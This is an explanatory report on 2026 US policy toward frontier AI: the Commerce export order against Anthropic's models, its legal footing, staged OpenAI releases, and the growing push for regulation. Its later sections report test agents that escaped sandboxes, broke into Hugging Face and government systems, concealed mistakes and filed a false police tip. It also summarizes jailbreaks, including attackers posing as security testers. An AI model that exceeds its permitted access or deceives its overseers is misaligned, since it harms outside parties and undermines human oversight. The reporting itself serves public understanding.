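Purchasing pressure works best on companies that want federal customers, most of which are already cooperating. It would have little effect on a developer that sells nothing to the government or its contractors. Just Security calls this the basic weakness of any voluntary program, which cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound".

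## Can the government stop a release without a new law?

The government has done so once, in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline three days after their launch. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to. Commerce's legal authority for the June order is doubtful, because the order treated a foreigner's use of a model as an export. No court has ruled on the question. An Anthropic customer sued but dropped the case after the models came back online.

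### The June export controls

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters against hacking, and Mythos 5 to the members of Project Glasswing without them. American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before the launch, according to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank. The U.S. government then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had found a way around Fable 5's filters.

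Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to hold back the new models but failed, one of them told Axios, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

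At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or deploy the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented the customer who sued. The requirement would last until Commerce revised or withdrew it.

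The order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone worldwide within hours because it could not check users' nationality in real time and violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. A billing address does not show citizenship, and one business account can serve employees from dozens of countries. Under the order, an engineer in Ohio on a work visa was a foreign national, while an American living in Paris was not. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

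On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organizations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, so the model without hacking filters returned before the one that had them. This makes some sense if the government cared mainly about who used the models, since it could check every organization on a list but not every member of the public.

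Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. In his third letter, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. He kept the right to require a license again if circumstances changed or if Anthropic should "fail to adhere to its commitments", according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw the letter.

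Anthropic listed its commitments more fully in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

- give designated officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them;
- tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and join the clearinghouse for software flaws;
- provide staff and computing power for joint security research;
- work with the government and competitors on a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

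Much of this built on work that Anthropic had done with officials for almost two years, but the June 30 letter made the arrangement less voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can decline to have its models tested. However, Commerce had said in writing that it might bring back the license requirement if Anthropic stopped cooperating on protocols for future models.

### What Amazon's researchers had found

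David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government showed officials the problem, that the officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's account that a tester had found a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

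After the controls ended, Anthropic reported that the Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

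If so, Fable 5's filters had blocked work that was never very dangerous. Anthropic had set them to block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and many that were probably harmless. It calls this last group a safety margin. A user who gets a request in that group past the filters gains nothing that weaker models would not provide. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique worked only on requests in the safety margin. Anthropic still trained a new filter to block the technique, and acknowledged that it would interrupt ordinary programming work more often.

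Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that public models, including Chinese ones, did not already pose. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the order had a factual basis (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Stamos organized an open letter against the controls, which nearly 150 security leaders had signed by June 16 (Axios, 2026, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*). The signatories included staff of Nvidia, Adobe and Google. They argued that it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders without a good reason while adversaries were advancing (Fortune, 2026).

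Stamos works for an AI security company, so he has a stake in the dispute. But anyone with Amazon's report can check his claim by giving the same code to an older model, as Anthropic says it did. The government has offered much less evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new filters and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", though it does not say whether they had reached that view by June 12.

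Officials may also have acted because they feared that a China-linked group had got into Mythos and might copy its abilities, according to a report mentioned by Tech Policy Press. That would explain why the letter focused on foreign military intelligence and why it covered Mythos 5 when the jailbreak concerned Fable 5. But the report had a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with the company.

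Some observers suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. But officials soon asked OpenAI, which had much better relations with the administration, to limit its next model too. The public evidence does not establish the motive, but it suggests that the jailbreak was too minor to justify a worldwide shutdown.

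### Is answering a prompt an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives Commerce power over civilian exports, which BIS exercises through the Export Administration Regulations. Most of the controls apply to listed products, but Part 744 covers dangerous users and uses. Under Part 744, BIS can send a company an "is-informed" letter requiring a license for a particular item or customer. The letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a federal rule.

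Commerce has regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before it published a broader restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). But no earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world. Kessler confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter.

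Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 744.22 of the regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. But Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, and the order applied equally to people from other countries, such as Canada, and to people with no link to military intelligence.

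The order applied to people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, a chipmaker may need a license before it shows a controlled design to a visiting Chinese engineer. The rule does not cover releases to US citizens or permanent residents.

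Applying this to Anthropic depends on what exactly the company was exporting. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities:

| What Commerce might control | Does an ordinary foreign user receive it? | Fit with the export rules |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | No, they stay on the company's servers | Good |
| Dangerous answers, such as a working exploit | Sometimes | Arguable, if the answer is information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
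| Any use of the running model | Yes | Poor |

The first possibility would have let Commerce restrict Anthropic's foreign employees who work with the weights, but not its customers. Anthropic probably needed some of those employees to fix the jailbreak. Commerce could justify its order only under the third possibility.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why that is difficult. A deemed export requires a "release", and BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the weights, the source code or the design. BIS has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said using software remotely is not an export. Those opinions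 were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter.

In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. Critics of the order say Congress would not need this bill if BIS already had that power. The bill is only modest evidence that BIS lacks it, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency probably has.

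Commerce's best reply is distillation, in which a foreign competitor sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Some of the model's abilities then leave the country, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to working out a program's source code from the object code that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, but the rules still exclude object code from deemed exports. If that laborious copying doesn't count as a release, distillation probably doesn't either. Because distillation takes so many questions, it is also a better reason to investigate heavy users than to ban ordinary foreign users.

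The second possibility, controlling dangerous answers, avoids the problem of release because the user clearly receives the answer. But the letter named the two models, not any kind of output, and did not identify a controlled item that the answers would help someone build. Most of what people ask Fable 5 has nothing to do with hacking. A ban on all use would make sense only if the filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and Anthropic and Stamos dispute that claim.

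Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible" on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The lawyers who wrote after reading the letter were more doubtful, and they have the better argument. Commerce could probably control the export of Mythos's weights, but its claim to control every foreigner's use of the model would hold only if a court read "release" much more broadly than the bureau had for years.

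### Why no court has answered the question

Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The company dropped the suit after Anthropic restored international access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

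The next challenge could easily end the same way. A court case usually takes months, and a top model may be out of date by the time a judge rules, so a developer gains more by negotiating. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove noted that open hostility with the administration could hinder the sale.

The Export Control Reform Act also makes a challenge harder, because it exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to contest an agency's action as arbitrary or poorly explained. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. But judges tend to defer to the executive branch on national security, and much of the evidence may be classified.

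### Other powers, and what limits them

The government might rely on other statutes next time, but none fits well. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to collect test results from developers, also lets the president put defense orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities. Officials could argue that reserving a model for banks and power companies allocates a service. But Congress designed the act to increase and direct supply during shortages. Before the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and a dangerous new AI model may not be scarce.

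The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency restrict dealings that involve foreign interests. The Treasury already uses it to keep certain cloud services from Russia. According to the Harvard essay, the act is an even weaker basis for blocking a release than the export rules, because the Berman Amendment bars controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify.

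Commerce could also publish a rule. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category in the export regulations, to set technical thresholds for every developer. Companies would then at least know whether the controls applied to them. However, the rule would not solve the problem of remote access, because a user who never receives the controlled item has not imported it.

Export and sanctions powers are also a weak way to stop a domestic release because a developer that checked passports or residence papers could keep serving Americans. The June order cut Americans off only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners. Such checks would be expensive and unpopular, but a company that feared another sudden shutdown might prepare them. An order would then block security researchers in allied countries without stopping American criminals from using the model.

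Turning these powers into a general approval system would also run into the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that a system of government approval for models would need new legislation for this reason. A letter about two models is harder to challenge on these grounds than an industry-wide program, and it concerns national security, where the Court may be more lenient. This gives officials a reason to keep acting one company at a time, a practice critics object to.

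The First Amendment is a less certain obstacle. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a license to publish his encryption program, and a federal district court agreed that the source code was speech. The case never produced a binding precedent. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people create with it, but not the weights. They expect courts to uphold an approval system with proper procedures even if the amendment applies.

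The June order lacked the procedures the Supreme Court required in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The Court held that a censor must decide quickly and go to court promptly to keep a film off the screen. Lutnick's letter set no deadline for a decision and provided no route to judicial review. If courts treated access to a model as protected speech, an order like this one would be hard to defend. But they might treat a working exploit as a tool rather than an expression of ideas, which would give the government more freedom to act.

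### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI received no public order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick on June 24, and two days later the company opened a limited preview to roughly 20 unnamed customers approved by the administration. In OpenAI's own tests, the model had been better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and had not crossed the company's risk threshold, according to O'Brien.

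For the approval process, OpenAI sent the government a list of proposed customers and got feedback on it. Its executives said they could not share details of how the White House decided, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. Altman publicly called the limited launch "bad news", and OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a source who said OpenAI had been working with officials on this release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI's cooperation therefore did not begin in response to that withdrawal, but the June order may still explain why OpenAI accepted a limit that it disliked.

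CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light". GPT-5.6 was due for public release on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began.

The White House denied that it had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said, and decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". This describes the executive order correctly, since the order creates no duty to wait, but it is hard to accept as an account of events. OpenAI had said publicly that it was limiting access at the government's request, and Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to the organizations in Lutnick's annex.

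Reports of government control over customer lists continued. On July 17, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that officials were now dictating which companies could use the newest models, according to a reprint in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). One said future rollouts would need explicit approval for each partner. CNBC also reported that Gold Eagle, the administration's new clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of these approvals. The White House repeated its denial. The government later described its own emails as naming partners "cleared" for early access, which supports CNBC's sources. Officials may have thought of their replies as advice while companies treated them as decisions, but a company that had watched the June shutdown had little reason to test whether the replies were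 binding.

### Releases from August to December

The first major release after the White House finished its framework went more smoothly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model it rated "critical" for cyber capability, meaning that the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI itself had slowed the release to add safety tests. It also put the model through the government's voluntary review, which Altman called a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Altman had some reason to speak politely about the review, since Lutnick interviewed him at a G20 meeting that week.

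OpenAI released Astra on September 3 to a limited set of organizations in its Daybreak program. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers could use Astra's strongest hacking abilities.

Astra was more dangerous than GPT-5.6 by OpenAI's own measure, yet the company planned to open it to the public after days instead of two weeks. The framework may have made officials faster and more predictable, or OpenAI may have learned to offer restrictions before officials asked for them. Outsiders can't tell which, because the framework is secret and neither side has published the results of the review.

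Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, each with a restricted Mythos version, and neither led to a public dispute like the one in June. Commerce does not appear to have sent another is-informed letter about an American model. The June order may have been an exception, or companies may now settle objections with officials before they announce a release.

### Is this licensing?

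The arrangement has critics on the left and right. A June post from the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it involuntary licensing with requirements that nobody knew, including the administration. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It worries more about how a president could secretly use the power. For example, officials could approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the list of partners is secret, so the public might not find out if it did.

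Kessler gave the critics their best evidence at the July hearing, when Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. When the official who can shut down a product says this about companies that decline to take part, the program is not voluntary in the ordinary sense.

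The arrangement still differs from real licensing in two ways. A company that ignores the framework breaks no law, and Commerce would have to defend a second order in court if the company challenged it. Nobody knows how a company's refusal would turn out. Even so, "de facto licensing" is a fair name for what happened in June and July. Whether the term still fits the autumn releases is harder to say, because so little is known about them.

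In an August 3 letter published by Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five Democratic senators warned that customers and allies may choose Chinese models if they cannot predict when Washington will cut off an American one. The senators asked for the criteria and legal authority behind the restrictions, and for the process for appealing them. Sacks had defended the June order, but he also came to worry about Chinese competition. He wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race," when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July with abilities close to Fable's.

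The defense of Commerce's action rests on the need for speed. A federal rule can take a year or more and a statute longer, while an attacker could use a serious jailbreak within hours. Anthropic said Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people. If officials honestly believed that those people could use Mythos's hacking abilities, waiting for better procedures would have been reckless. The shutdown was also limited. It lasted less than three weeks, left Anthropic's other models running, and ended with a stronger filter and a promise of earlier government testing.

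Few of the critics oppose all emergency action. The senators want the government to be able "to act quickly when genuine risks arise", and Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process. The need for speed can justify sending the letter before hearing from the company, but it does not explain why Commerce gave no detailed reasons in the following eighteen days, or why it restricted every foreigner when its stated concern was military intelligence in a few countries.

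Other regulators are both fast and accountable. In an emergency, the Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's operating certificate immediately. The airline then has 48 hours to ask the independent National Transportation Safety Board to review whether an emergency exists, and the board must decide within five days. On that schedule, Anthropic could have had a ruling well before Mythos 5 returned to its first users on June 26.

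## What increased the pressure for rules during 2026?

From July 2026 on, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into outside organizations' computers during tests. In September, current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic warned publicly about the existential risks of their companies' products, and two senators cited the break-ins when they asked for a vote on their AI bill. Large majorities of Americans told pollsters they wanted safety rules. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, after a campaign in which candidates of both parties talked about AI.

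### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with their safeguards reduced. The models worked as agents, programs that carry out long series of steps without waiting for a person. OpenAI had built the test environment to keep them off the open internet, but they found a previously unknown flaw in it, got online, and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. OpenAI (2026) said the models went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

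Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords and some internal data, according to OpenAI's August technical report. They also used exposed logins for four accounts on other services. OpenAI's customers were unaffected. The known damage was modest, but the agents had gained administrator-level control over part of Hugging Face's systems, and a criminal with that access could have done much more harm.

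Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. When it announced the break-in on July 16, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose model the agent used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the break-in ended. It linked the activity to the break-in the next day and told the public on July 21.

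OpenAI had missed several chances to act earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, OpenAI shut down an internal software server after finding that agents had taken it over. It resumed the hacking tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet a day later. The company conceded that "some early signals" could have led to a faster response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Basu cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

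OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that did most of the hacking, and it says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity. The case therefore supports rules on internal testing and incident reporting more strongly than it supports government approval of releases.

### Anthropic's break-ins

Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on July 30 and a fourth on September 9. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected.

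In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data in bulk, and deleted records. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts but stopped after recognizing they were real. The fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

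Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. That search missed the January case, which staff found in August while collecting records for METR. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It has notified the affected parties and given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have relied so heavily on those statements. Researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. This makes the problem harder to fix, because better network security would have prevented all four incidents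 but would not correct a model's willingness to do harm to finish a task.

Government testers had a similar problem. On August 4, Britain's AISI reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of a hacking test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as it normally did then but no longer does. A law requiring government testing would therefore also have to set security rules for the testers.

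### The disclosures of September and October

On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, in which its models had concealed mistakes, looked for passwords they had no permission to use, and uploaded files to public websites (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, said the company was disclosing them voluntarily because the industry had no common standard. OpenAI also set itself deadlines of six business days for clear cases and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases that involve other organizations will take longer.

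A week later, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal on June 18 while researching public spending on medicines (TechSpot, *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system*, 2026). The agent opened non-public files but did not reach individuals' medical records. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) called this possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Albanese said his officials had learned of the breach almost three months after it happened. OpenAI apologized on September 29 for not telling them sooner (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). By October 2 it had revealed a hack of another Australian agency (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another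 hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026).

OpenAI's agents had also posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and tried to hack U.S. government websites. On September 26, sources told Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). That number includes failed attempts and tests in which staff were trying to provoke bad behavior, and most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone outside the companies. It is therefore a better measure of how often models try to get around restrictions than of how often they succeed. OpenAI still considered the problem serious enough to pause training of its most capable models.

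Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, described milder incidents. Claude models had run commands on outside servers through a basic flaw, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and submitted forms on real websites, some of which belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies and described the effects as minimal.

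One of the forms Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted was a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On July 18 it landed on a Philadelphia police site and wrote that it might have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told the model not to log in or enter personal data but had not ruled out submitting forms. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the site had marked the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators, and that the police did not know about it until Anthropic called in October. The police described the delay as "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access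 for its internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed it | When the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | July 16 from Hugging Face; July 21 from OpenAI | 3 to 8 days |
| Australian health portal | June 18 | OpenAI | September 23 | 14 weeks |
| False murder tip | July 18 | Anthropic | October 9 | 12 weeks |
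| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, in August | September 9 | About 8 months |
| Earliest of OpenAI's six incidents | October 2025 | OpenAI | September 16 | About 11 months |

The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in fastest because the victim caught it. In the other cases, disclosure depended on a developer searching its own records and choosing to publish what it found. This makes companies hard to compare, because a developer that has disclosed nothing may have safer models or may not have searched its records.

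Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, used the incidents to press congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. They wrote that hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Many security experts say basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. They are probably right, but this doesn't weaken the senators' case much, because two of the best-funded AI companies in the world did not have those controls in place.

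### Attacks by people who use AI

In the incidents above, no person was trying to harm the victim. Criminals and spies also use AI, and the best-documented cases come from companies whose products they used or attacked.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and demanded ransoms, some of more than $500,000. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude had been used in a spying campaign against about 30 companies and government agencies, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers got past Claude's training by pretending to be security testers. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making a few important decisions. Only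 a small number of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for them to check its account.

Amazon's security team described a third case in February 2026. A Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attacker relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and moved on from better-defended networks.

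These cases show that AI lets a few people, including some who could not have done so before, attack many targets at once. According to the published accounts, none of the attacks depended on finding unknown flaws, as Mythos can. All three came before Mythos and used models that anyone could buy access to. They are therefore good evidence for account checks and monitoring on ordinary models, but not much evidence on whether to restrict the most capable ones. The Hugging Face break-in is more relevant there, because OpenAI's agents found and exploited unknown flaws in real systems. A person who wanted to cause damage could direct a similar model to do the same.

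The record of misuse is probably incomplete, since attacks that use open-weight models are hard to trace.

### What Americans told pollsters

The widely quoted figure that 91 percent of Americans want guardrails for AI comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Associated Press and the research center NORC also asked about AI in the same month (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Both were national polls of adults.

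| Poll and release date | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 30, 2026 | How important is it that the United States establish guardrails for AI systems? | 74% very important, 17% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac, September 30, 2026 | Should AI developers have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac, September 30, 2026 | What should U.S. companies do about the pace of development? (four options) | 47% slow down, 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety |
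| AP-NORC, October 8, 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, 27% about right |

(The questions are paraphrased from the pollsters' summaries.)

The 91 percent figure is the least informative of these. "Guardrails" can mean anything from a warning label to a licensing system, and the question mentioned no drawback. The question about independent standards is better because it included one, and support was almost as high. But it did not specify who would write the standards, and the result does not show whether Americans would still want them if Chinese developers had none.

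*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that about eight in ten people told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. This suggests that safety has broader appeal, but people could call every goal important without choosing between them, so the poll doesn't show how voters would react to a law that delayed a popular product.

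The polls also show little evidence that the summer's incidents changed public opinion. In September, 53 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, before the break-ins and Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. Even after months of news about rogue agents, 52 percent said they worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 percent worried more about autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The incidents probably had more effect on members of Congress and the companies than on the public, which was already wary.

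### Money and votes in the midterms

The AI industry started spending on elections early. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates), began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group wants one national standard instead of state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for the U.S. House. State legislators could see that if they sponsored such a bill, the group might spend against them too. Meta set up separate groups for state elections.

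Campaigners for stricter rules had less money than their opponents, but in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The contest was therefore partly between AI companies. The two sides' early commitments do not show how much each had spent by November.

Observers disagree about how much AI mattered in the vote. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, said AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country", according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also concluded that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that pro-safety groups had done well.

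Sanders and Transformer could both be right, because candidates can talk constantly about an issue that changes few votes. Transformer's view of the results is more convincing. Few Americans told AP-NORC that either party had an advantage on AI, so the issue probably didn't move many voters between parties. But 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, which may have added a little to the Democrats' large victory.

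The campaign groups' results are also weak evidence of what voters think about AI. Such groups often support candidates who are likely to win anyway, and much of their advertising is about other subjects. In a year when Democrats won easily, a group that backed more Democrats would look effective whatever its message was.

WilmerHale found that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centers. Most of the campaign debate did not concern frontier models either. Voters angry about electricity bills may welcome action by Congress against AI companies, but they have not asked for models to be tested for hacking capabilities before release. New members therefore have considerable freedom to decide how to carry out their mandate to act on AI.

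### Who wants rules, and who resists them

Sanders, whose demands are the most far-reaching, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has compared AI to nuclear technology and proposes a joint House-Senate committee like the one Congress set up for atomic energy in 1946. In the House, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran are forming a caucus on AI safety. Whitesides wants targeted rules against the most serious risks, rather than inaction or a ban on AI.

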